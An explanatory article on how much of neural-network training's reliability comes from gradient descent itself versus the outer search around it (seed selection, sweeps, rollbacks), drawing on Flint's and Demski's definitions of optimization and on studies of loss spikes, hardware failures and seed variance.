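# Seed selection, hyperparameter sweeps and population-based training as an outer optimizer

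## What is being optimized, and by what, when a neural network is trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. Nearly all training today uses gradient descent, an algorithm that measures the network's error on example data, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

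Developers rarely rely on a single training run, though textbook accounts usually describe only one. They start several, or several hundred, with different random choices and settings, abandon those that go badly, and publish or deploy the best. Picking among random starts is called seed selection, and trying many settings is called a hyperparameter sweep. In population-based training, developers replace weak networks with copies of strong ones during training. Each of these methods adds a further search on top of gradient descent. So when training reliably produces a working network, it is not obvious how much of the reliability comes from gradient descent and how much from the search around it.

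### Twenty runs of one network

In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018), Phang, Févry and Bowman adapted the large, 24-layer version of BERT, a language model Google released that year, to a set of small tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they added an output layer with random weights and trained the whole network on the task's examples. They did this twenty times for each of the smallest tasks and reported the best result.

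Each of the twenty attempts is a training run: one execution of the training algorithm, from initial weights to final weights. Within a run, the loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. In its plainest form a gradient step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Phang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, computed each step from a batch of 24 examples, and stopped after three passes through the data. Because a batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one, and the method goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

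The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes are hyperparameters, which are settings of the training procedure that a run's gradient steps never change. The random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, here mainly the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. All twenty runs used the same hyperparameters and started from the same copy of BERT, differing only in their seeds. The researchers compared the runs by validation score, which is performance on examples held out from the gradient updates.

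Training a neural network can involve two loops. The inner loop is the sequence of gradient steps within one run. The outer loop selects among runs, for example by starting twenty, comparing their validation scores and keeping one. Either a program or a person with a spreadsheet can run the outer loop.

The outer loop mattered because some training runs failed. BERT's developers had warned that the large version sometimes fails on small datasets, and Phang and colleagues found runs that ended close to random guessing. When they cut a sentiment task down to 5,000 examples, five of the twenty runs failed this way. Each restart also drew its own 5,000 examples, so the failures can't all be attributed to starting weights. The headline score comes from the best run, so it doesn't reflect those five failures. For the small tasks on the public leaderboard, the researchers used up to a hundred restarts.

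### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

To ask which loop is responsible for the result, we need a definition of "optimize" that applies to both. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that keeps this tendency despite disturbances (perturbations) along the way. A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where all of them come to rest.

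The definition covers the whole physical system without first dividing it into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. It is close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor. One reviewer of the essay remarked that this makes the clause about perturbations redundant, since a system that remains inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still reach the target. This is correct if "configuration" includes everything about the system, which in a training run is more than the weights. Many recipes lower the learning rate during training, so scrambling a run's weights near the end is not equivalent to starting a fresh run from those scrambled weights.

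Flint's worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It runs gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 on the function f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is two. The slope of f is 4x(x² − 2). At a first guess of 1.0 the slope is −4, so the guess moves up to 1.004, and from there it moves slowly towards 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the running estimate with 5 halfway through, the slope becomes 460, the next step brings the estimate down to 4.54, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software does not recover like this. A web server would probably crash or return nonsense if someone overwrote one of its central variables.

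Flint overstates the case when he says that the starting estimate can be any number. If it is a negative number such as −1, the program settles on −1.41421, the other point where f is zero. If it is exactly 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. Positive values up to about 15.8, a limit that depends on the step size, lead to the right root. Somewhat larger values overshoot past zero and may end at either root. Beyond roughly 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges.

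Flint proposes three ways of measuring an optimizing system.

A system's *robustness* is the number of dimensions along which we can disturb it and have it still reach its target, and how large a disturbance it can withstand along each. The square-root program can recover from changes to its estimate but from few other disturbances.

*Duality* is how cleanly a system divides into an engine and the object it optimizes. The program divides cleanly into the loop, which is the engine, and the estimate, which is the object, whereas a growing tree does not divide at all. Highly dual systems tend to tolerate damage to the object but break when the engine is damaged.

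A system is *retargetable* if a tiny change can give it a new target and leave it just as robust. For example, changing the 2 in the program's slope formula to a 3 makes the program find the square root of three.

On the last two points, a training run is much like the program. The weights are the object, and the training code, the data and the hardware are the engine. If the labels on the training examples are swapped, the same code will optimize toward a different network. Gradient steps respond to a bad value in the weights, but if someone sets the learning rate a thousand times too high, no gradient step will lower it, because the learning rate is part of the engine. It is harder to say how robust a run is to changes in its weights.

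### Does a single training run qualify?

Flint does discuss a computer running gradient descent, but he asks the reader to imagine that the objective is globally convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped: a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and as a result every local minimum is also a global one. On such a function gradient descent with a suitable step size gets to the bottom from anywhere. The basin is the whole space and the question answers itself. (His square-root function is not convex, which is why it has two places to end up and a dead spot between them.)

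The loss of a neural network is "profoundly non-convex", according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), with a vast number of local minima, saddle points and flat plateaus. The paper adds that optimization is often easier in practice than worst-case theory suggests, and that gradient methods provably reach or come near a global minimum for some networks with far more weights than training examples. General results are scarce. Even for two-layer networks, *Gradient flow in the kernel learning problem* (2025) lists the shape of the loss landscape and the long-run course of training among questions that are "still largely open". The notable exception is the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the loss becomes convex.

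*SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proves one of the more general theorems. It covers gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. Under every such flow, the weights either settle at a point where the slope is zero or grow without limit while the loss approaches some fixed value. The paper also proves that there is a threshold ε > 0 such that any flow whose loss once comes within ε of the best attainable level goes on to reach that level.

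In Flint's terms, the second result is a guaranteed basin of attraction. The guarantee is modest because the theorem establishes that ε exists without giving its size, so it does not show how often a random start leads into the basin. Kranz and colleagues also state that their methods cannot yet prove the same for SGD, which is what people use in practice.

Their paper also affects how "target" can be defined. When the function to be learned is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the network and dataset are big enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights bring it to zero. A target set of perfect weights would then be empty. (Adding a penalty on large weights restores a minimum.) It is safer to define the target as all networks with a loss below some level, which includes many different weight settings.

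In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained tiny networks of different sizes on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, are enough to represent XOR perfectly. They trained a thousand networks of each size for 10,000 steps. Each step used all four training points, so the differences between runs came from the random starting weights.

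| Hidden units | Runs with the right decision boundary | Runs with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The two-unit network's basin covers about half of the random starts if the target is a correct boundary between the two classes, but fewer than a fifth if the target is zero loss. With ten units, the basin covers nearly all of them for either target. The algorithm and the data are the same throughout, so whether gradient descent is a robust optimizing system depends on the network and the target. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. Current theory does not settle how strongly training a large modern network with SGD qualifies as an optimizing system, which is an empirical question.

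### Selection and control

An ordinary optimization solver finds the optimum in the basin of attraction of its starting point, so its result depends on where it starts. MathWorks describes the standard remedy in the documentation for its optimization software. A tool called MultiStart runs the solver from many starting points so that the search covers more than one basin.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimization" for two processes that they should distinguish. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries others, and finally outputs one. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one does not change the value of the next, and only the final output matters. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects the rest. Demski thinks a filter has limited power because it acts only once, while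 natural selection is far more powerful because it iterates. A control process gets a single path, so it cannot try several and keep the best. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and each adjustment changes what it can do next.

Keeping the best of N runs is the simplest form of selection, a filter. Each run produces a finished candidate with a score, and the result from one seed does not affect the result from another.

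Gradient descent is harder to classify. Demski puts SGD "solidly" on the selection side. Training is judged as a search is, by its final result, so it doesn't matter if the network is useless for the first million steps. Yet a gradient step also resembles control, because the algorithm measures the slope at its current position, moves, and must take its next measurement from wherever it lands. Demski partly concedes this when he likens local search to a controller working inside a larger search, and he ends by suggesting that "selection" and "control" may distinguish kinds of analysis better than kinds of object.

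The same disagreement came up again seven years later, when *Optimisation* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) listed gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and neither accepts nor rejects anything. Another replied that it selects among all the possible small steps, with the slope as the criterion. The objection seems right about the mechanics, since the algorithm computes one direction from the slope at one point and steps that way without scoring any alternative. The reply describes the effect of a step reasonably well, but by the same reasoning a thermostat would be a selection process, because it "chooses" between on and off.

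Selection may also happen inside a single training run. Frankle and Carbin explain their XOR results by supposing that a large network contains many overlapping small ones, and that training succeeds when at least one of them has good starting weights. They took ten-unit networks that had been trained to zero loss, removed all but two units, and reset the remaining weights to their original starting values. When retrained, these two-unit networks reached zero loss about 80% of the time, compared with 17.6% for two-unit networks with new random weights. The XOR experiment cannot show whether this explanation applies to larger networks. If it does, part of what looks like steering is selection among sets of starting weights that the network already contained.

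Whether we describe training as selection or control affects what we can measure. As Demski points out, a selection process has explicit options, so we can compare its output with a randomly chosen one. With a controller, we have to make a judgement about paths it never took. Running the same network from twenty seeds shows some of those paths. Phang and colleagues plotted the scores of all twenty restarts, which gives direct evidence about how wide the inner loop's basin is that would be lost if they had reported only the best score.

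### Two senses of goal-directedness

"Goal-directed" can describe the training process or the network it produces. Training is goal-directed to the extent that it reliably reaches its target from different starting points and despite perturbations. The trained network is goal-directed to the extent that its own behaviour is organized around reaching some outcome.

Training that succeeds from almost any seed does not imply that the trained network is itself an optimizing system, or vice versa. Flint gives the example of a network that identifies faces in images by passing each image once through its layers. He counts it as an AI system but not as an optimizing system, and this would be true even if its training would have succeeded from almost any seed. Conversely, a training recipe that fails from nineteen seeds out of twenty could, from the twentieth, produce a game-playing network that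 pursues a win whatever its opponent tries.

Demski quotes a passage about a bottle cap from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 work on trained models that themselves become optimizers. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not optimizing for anything; people optimized it to do that job. Training optimizes a network in roughly the way people optimized the cap. Whether the network also searches for ways to reach some objective of its own is a separate question about what happens inside it. Douglas makes the related point that selection in general can create things that consistently reach an outcome without intending to.

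Flint's definition suits the training process better than it suits the model. The reviewer who called part of it redundant objected more seriously that it leaves out learning. According to the reviewer, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and a definition that omits this ability would have to count pandemics and runaway global warming as optimizing systems. This is a serious objection to a theory of agents. It matters much less for the training process, where the main question is from how many starts, and through how much disturbance, training still converges on a good network. The answer can depend on whether the system is defined as a single run or as all twenty runs together with whoever chose among them.

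## How much disturbance can a single training run correct on its own?

A single training run, with nobody watching it and nothing to restart it, can be disturbed by noise in its weights, a change in data order, a learning rate that is too high, a batch of bad data, or a processor failure. The run corrects a disturbance on its own if further gradient steps bring it back to its target.

The answer again depends on whether the target is a low loss or, more strictly, the particular region of weights that the undisturbed run would have reached. A run can miss that region and still reach a low loss.

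### A learning rate that is too high

The simplest loss with a minimum is a parabola, L(x) = ½cx². Here x is the distance of a single weight from its best value, and c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope at x is cx, so one gradient step with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

Each step multiplies the error by the factor 1 − ηc, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηc)^t times its starting value. If η is below 1/c, the factor is between 0 and 1, and the weight moves towards the minimum without overshooting. If η is between 1/c and 2/c, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. If η is above 2/c, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the run diverges.

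When the loss is a parabola, a training run can recover from any disturbance to its weight, however large, or from none at all, depending on the learning rate.

The step size can be far below the limit, as it is in Flint's square-root program. The curvature of his function at √2 is 16, so the limit is 2/16, or 0.125, and his step size is 0.001. With a step size above 0.125, the program would no longer settle on the root.

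A neural network's loss has a different curvature in each direction through the space of its weights. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. If the loss were a many-dimensional parabola, the same calculation would hold in each direction, and the run would diverge once the sharpness exceeded 2/η.

### The edge of stability

In practice the sharpness usually climbs to 2/η, and training continues anyway. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025) study this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, for the simple case where every gradient step uses the whole dataset. The sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons nobody has yet explained. When it passes 2/η, the weights start to oscillate and the loss goes up, as they would on the parabola. Then the sharpness drops back below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the loss comes down again. After that,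 the sharpness hovers around 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. In one run, which trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 3,000, and training continued for thousands more steps.

The explanation needs one more term than the parabola has. Suppose the weights are oscillating around a point w along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from it. Writing S for the sharpness, the gradient at that position is approximately

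∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second drives the oscillation, but it averages out over time because x changes sign with each overshoot. The third points along the gradient of the sharpness, so every step against the full gradient also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This effect accumulates because the third term contains x², which is never negative. Larger oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness faster, and lower sharpness damps the oscillations.

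Cohen and Damian's team average out the oscillations to get a smooth path, called the central flow, along which the loss never rises. Their derivation is informal, but it accurately predicted the training curves of several kinds of network.

In a talk titled *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) said that gradient descent converges because its own steps keep the curvature small. So although gradient steps never change the learning rate, they can move the weights to a place where the same rate is no longer too high. Cohen claims only that "if you start stable, you remain stable", and the proof needs further assumptions. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise from random batches has a similar effect, so the sharpness levels off before it reaches 2/η.

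A run that starts above the curvature limit can sometimes recover too. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model of two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product has to match a target number. At a learning rate of 0.95, the limit is 2.11. The run starts above it, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01.

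When the target is zero, a line of algebra shows why. Let s = w₁² + w₂² be the curvature at the minimum, and let e = w₁w₂ be the error. One gradient step changes s by ηe²(ηs − 4). If s lies between 2/η and 4/η, a small error grows at first, but s shrinks meanwhile, and the run settles once s falls below 2/η. If s starts above 4/η, it can only grow, and the run never settles. In this toy model, then, a run can correct a learning rate up to twice the stable limit, but nobody has a comparably precise limit for large networks.

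### Changed weights and reordered data

The standard test of sensitivity to data order comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

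If the error stays flat along the line between the two copies, both are in the same low-error region, and the researchers call them linearly mode connected. If the error rises along the line, a barrier separates them. Frankle and Dziugaite's team treated a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

When they copied the networks before any training, only a small digit classifier passed. For the others, the error in the middle of the line climbed to the level of random guessing. Copies made later did end in the same region, and the change came early in training:

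| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies end in one region |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The researchers also gave the later copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run of their own, to check whether the result arose because later copies have less training left in which to drift apart. The results were indistinguishable from those of the shorter runs.

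Reshuffling the data disturbs every later step, so it doesn't show how large a single disturbance a run can correct. To test this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on identical data in identical order and added noise to one copy's weights once. At the very start of training, changing one weight of a ResNet-20 was enough to send the copies to different regions. After only 0.5% of training, the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers. Past the halfway point, only very large noise, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still separated the copies.

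A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made runs less sensitive, but neither removed the early instability. More training does not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model from several stages of its original training, the version with the most original training had the largest barriers on two language tasks.

Early training is therefore fragile for the stricter target, but the same experiments suggest it is robust when the target is only a low loss. The ResNet-20 networks in the 2019 study reached 91.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three initializations, and Kwok's team trained long enough for their networks to converge to similar performance. A push at the start changes where the run ends up but has little effect on the network's score, though comparisons across seeds show that networks with equal scores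 can still behave differently. In Flint's terms, the set of all good networks has a wide basin of attraction from the first step, while any one region of good networks gains a wide basin only after training has begun.

### Loss spikes and bad batches

The most common visible disturbance in large language models is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Many spikes go away on their own. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes several in two biology models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Validation losses from before and after each prominent spike showed no meaningful damage. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes a 546-billion-parameter model in which most spikes passed within about a dozen steps. The team's 7- and 30-billion-parameter models had no explosive spikes.

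Other spikes last longer and do more harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly matter, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores towards random guessing. Ling's developers programmed the run to skip the update when it detected a spike and to mix the skipped data back in later, but they still found spikes hard to eliminate completely.

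The optimizer may be part of the cause. Most large models train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Adam moves the weight by roughly ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, so a weight whose recent gradients were small gets a relatively large step. If gradients suddenly grow, v takes a while to catch up, and the steps are too big until it does. *COPUS* (2026) attributes some of its spikes to this lag. They appeared when the developers increased the batch size and the learning rate together, and they ended within a few steps, once v had adjusted. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) also identifies this kind of rescaling by √v as a primary trigger.

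Molybog and colleagues offer a somewhat different account, in which Adam's steps become large and almost unrelated to the downhill direction. It is not yet known whether spikes in large runs work like the two-weight example, where the run leaves a steep place and settles in a flatter one.

Bad data can start a spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the beginning of training to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token (a word or word fragment) repeated for the entire input.

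Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM gave a different result. As Molybog's team recount, whenever the loss spiked, PaLM's developers returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) from about 100 steps before the spike, skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and continued. The spike did not come back. Skipping data and rewinding the weights changes two things at once, so this alone doesn't identify the culprit. But the developers also fed the skipped batches to the model later, and those caused no spike either. The batches had done harm only in combination with the state of the run at that moment. (Accounts of how often this happened differ: Molybog's team write of dozens of spikes, *COPUS* of roughly 20.)

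This makes "corrupted batch" a less clear-cut kind of disturbance, because an ordinary batch can also disrupt training if it arrives when the optimizer is in a vulnerable state. A developer can filter out a page of repeated tokens before training starts, but a filter that looks only at the data won't catch the ordinary batch.

### Hardware failures and the OPT-175B run

Gradient steps cannot correct a hardware failure that stops training. Large runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, working in lockstep. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs in which a single failure forced the entire job to restart. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

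Larger clusters fail more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports a daily failure rate of 1.5% per machine in one of Alibaba's clusters and calculates that, at that rate, a system of 1,000 GPUs would have an 84.8% chance of a failure on any given day.

Meta had both kinds of trouble while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and published its logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware over two months on 992 GPUs, and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT 175B*, a web page that cites the logbook, reports that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

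OPT's loss also diverged several times, and recovering from this required judgement about how training was going, which restarting after a crash does not. The team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. They looked for checkpoints where the run's numerical scaling was still healthy and after which the activations, the signals inside the network, would shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in training they also lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched from Adam to plain SGD, saw progress stall, and switched back.

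### Rollbacks as selection

In a rollback, developers discard recent training and resume from an earlier checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full record of rollbacks in six language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps. That model's loss was normally around 0.9 in the first of its two training phases. Every half hour, a program checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before those steps. Checkpoints were about 250 steps apart, and engineers could manually go back further.

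The team counts 40 rewinds of more than 250 steps, 35 of which followed a spike. The longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training. In the first phase, 184 of the 267 spikes happened on branches the team later discarded, so the path that led to the final model contains fewer than a third of them.

One episode shows that a simple restart can fail. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. Training got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. If the restarts from both checkpoints read the same batches, then, as in the PaLM result, training avoided the spike by reaching the same data along a slightly different path. A thousand steps later the problem returned, and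 the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.

In Demski's terms, this is selection, because a failed branch leaves the checkpoint unchanged and the operator can try again from it. Each branch is a candidate, and its loss is the score. The monitoring program rejects branches until one keeps its loss in the normal range.

The amount of selection is small because the branches share almost all of their history. The filter also uses only the training loss, so it cannot identify a network that generalizes better. Only some interventions count as selection. OPT's developers were selecting when they chose which checkpoint to restart from, but lowering the learning rate was a way of steering the run.

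The K2 Team also tested whether the size of the gradient gives advance warning of a spike. They found a signal only in the last ten steps before the spike, when the rise may already be part of it. This suggests that operators need selection because they can't predict spikes early enough to avoid them, but can still wait for a failure and try again.

Discarded branches don't show that gradient steps would have failed to correct the disturbance, because the restart cut them short. Most spikes in Molybog's largest run recovered in about the time the K2 monitor needs to raise an alarm, so some of the discarded branches might have recovered too. The largest model went through 154 spikes on the path that the K2 Team kept.

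### Where smooth runs come from

Some runs need little or no intervention. The BioMatrix models recovered from every spike on their own, although they started from models that were already trained. Gradient descent also corrected nearly every disturbance in the K2 Team's run of a 3.7-billion-parameter model, which had 225 spikes on its final path and needed one rollback in 1.1 million steps.

Closely related runs needed different numbers of rollbacks. The team's 7-billion-parameter model used a very similar recipe and the same collection of text, but needed 43. Their 32-billion-parameter model saw the same batches as the 7-billion one at every step, and needed 13. Neither the data nor model size alone accounts for the differences.

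A run may also be smooth because of failures that happened before it began. OPT's developers left out parts of a large public text collection, some because including them made gradient spikes more likely in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The K2 Team used a search on small models to help choose their learning rates.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes the clearest case, a chemistry model called MIST whose loss sometimes jumped and stayed up despite further training. The developers could not trace the jumps to particular data. They tried different numerical precision, tokenizers, batch sizes and learning rates. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps, but it slowed training and left a higher final loss. The solution was to rearrange the network's normalization layers together with lowering β₂, the Adam setting that controls how long old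 gradients affect v. A lower β₂ lets v adjust faster to new gradients, which fits the explanation that spikes occur when v lags behind.

The loss curve of the repaired MIST run shows no such jump. Someone who saw only that curve would credit gradient descent with robustness that partly came from comparing failed runs. Similarly, when a large run is reported to have had no rollbacks, it may be able to survive large disturbances, or its developers may have already removed the settings that cause them.

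Telling these apart requires disturbing a run on purpose, or at least leaving its failures uncorrected. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which uses small language models, does not retune failing runs, because the share of runs that converge is one of the things it is meant to measure. It cites an earlier measurement on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, in which about one run in ten diverged within the first 5% of its training budget.

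The table sorts the disturbances by what corrects them. "Operator" includes monitoring programs that act on an operator's behalf.

| Disturbance | Gradient steps | Operator | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise or a new data order at the start | Usually reach a similar loss | Not needed | Run usually ends in a different region |
| Modest weight noise or a new data order later on | Usually reach the same region | Not needed | Little |
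| Learning rate somewhat above the stable limit | Can move the weights to lower curvature | Often not needed | The learning rate itself |
| Learning rate far above the limit | Diverge | Lowers the rate and restarts from a checkpoint | The steps thrown away |
| Bad batch that causes a narrow spike | Usually recover within about a dozen steps | Can filter the data beforehand | Little |
| Wide spike | Sometimes recover | Rolls back, and may skip batches | The steps thrown away |
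| Lasting jump in the loss, as in MIST | Do not recover | Changes the recipe and trains again | The original run |
| Hardware failure that stops the job | Stop | Replaces the machine and reloads a checkpoint | The steps since that checkpoint |

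## How different are runs that differ only in their random seed?

The gain from keeping the best of twenty runs depends on how much the runs differ, and it is zero if all twenty produce equivalent networks.

The seed controls different things in different kinds of training. In pretraining, a network learns from scratch on a large body of text, and the seed usually sets all its initial weights and the order of the data. Fine-tuning continues from an existing model, so the seed sets only the data order and the initial weights of any added parts, as in the twenty BERT runs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, the seed also affects which attempts it makes.

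Two runs with the same seed can give different results, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve question answering, reports two runs with the same seed that scored 0.5333 and 0.5343. Across three data-order seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.0054, about five times that gap.

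The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical run's score lies from the average, and researchers often estimate it from only three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval around a three-run estimate extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With five runs, the interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A modest difference between two such estimates is therefore weak evidence that the true standard deviations differ.

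### Pretraining

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) published a detailed comparison of pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained 45 new language models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. An earlier project had trained one model of each size with the same recipe, which made ten seeds per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of text. The seed set the initial weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into batches.

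Within each size, accuracy followed much the same path whatever the seed, with the first real gains at about step 1,000. The only two outliers among the fifty runs were 410-million-parameter models. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. If all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have been in the largest size less than 4% of the time. Larger models may be more prone to this, but two failures are weak evidence.

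The weights of these two runs showed signs of trouble before their scores did. The team summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size of the weights, and used these to divide training into five stages. The stable runs passed through the stages in order. The two outliers entered one stage too early, skipped the next and later fell back. The stages predicted final accuracy reliably only once a run had completed at least 120,000 steps, which limits their use as an early warning.

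Models trained with different seeds also gave different answers despite having similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Kappa between seeds reached about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a typical four-option question, a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same option about 62% of the time. Part of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong.

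To find out which random choices matter, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model five times for each of three options:

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

These differences between runs are small. According to the team's fitted scaling law, doubling the model's size would lower the loss by about 0.09, which is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs.

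If the two sources of randomness acted independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, though five runs per option are too few to rule out independence. Kim and colleagues see the result as agreeing with earlier findings that a small instability can produce most of the variation in the final loss. It also fits the experiment in which two copies of a ResNet-20 that differed in one weight at the start ended up in different regions.

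Networks with nearly the same loss may still have learned different things. When Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of three separately trained networks, the loss fell below the limit they estimate for a single network of any size trained on the same data. Averaging the outputs of identical networks would not have changed the loss. But averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks brought benchmark scores close to random guessing, as one would expect if the runs had ended in separate regions of weight space. When the runs all continued from the same pretrained Llama model, averaging their weights worked slightly better than averaging their outputs.

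Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set at a larger scale, ten 7-billion-parameter models that another group trained from different seeds but did not release. Repeating a run the size of OPT-175B just to measure the spread across seeds would be very costly.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning results can vary much more, particularly on small datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. They combined up to 25 sets of starting weights for the output layer with up to 25 data orders, which let them separate the two effects. The two contributed about equally to the spread in scores, and some starting weights did well on all four tasks.

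Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, covered more tasks with fewer runs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, from five seeds on 13 tasks in the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. Besides accuracy, they measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same question. (They call their measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation.) The results for six of the tasks show how widely the spread can range:

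| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Same answer from two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% |
| WiC (word senses) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 12.2 | 76.2% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (whether one text follows from another) | 69.6% | 18.2 | 71.8% |

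A standard deviation of 18 points suggests that some runs failed. RTE is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and its GLUE average was 84.0%. Five runs would have the SuperGLUE average and spread if three scored about 84.5% and two scored about 47%, no better than guessing. If that is what happened, the successful runs were about equally good, and the seed mainly determined whether a run succeeded.

The team also tested the folklore that 42 is a lucky seed. None of their five seeds, including 42, did consistently better across tasks. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that some starting weights did well on every task tested. Dodge's team tried each set of weights with many data orders, so they could detect an average advantage. A single seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, and five seeds are too few to separate their effects.

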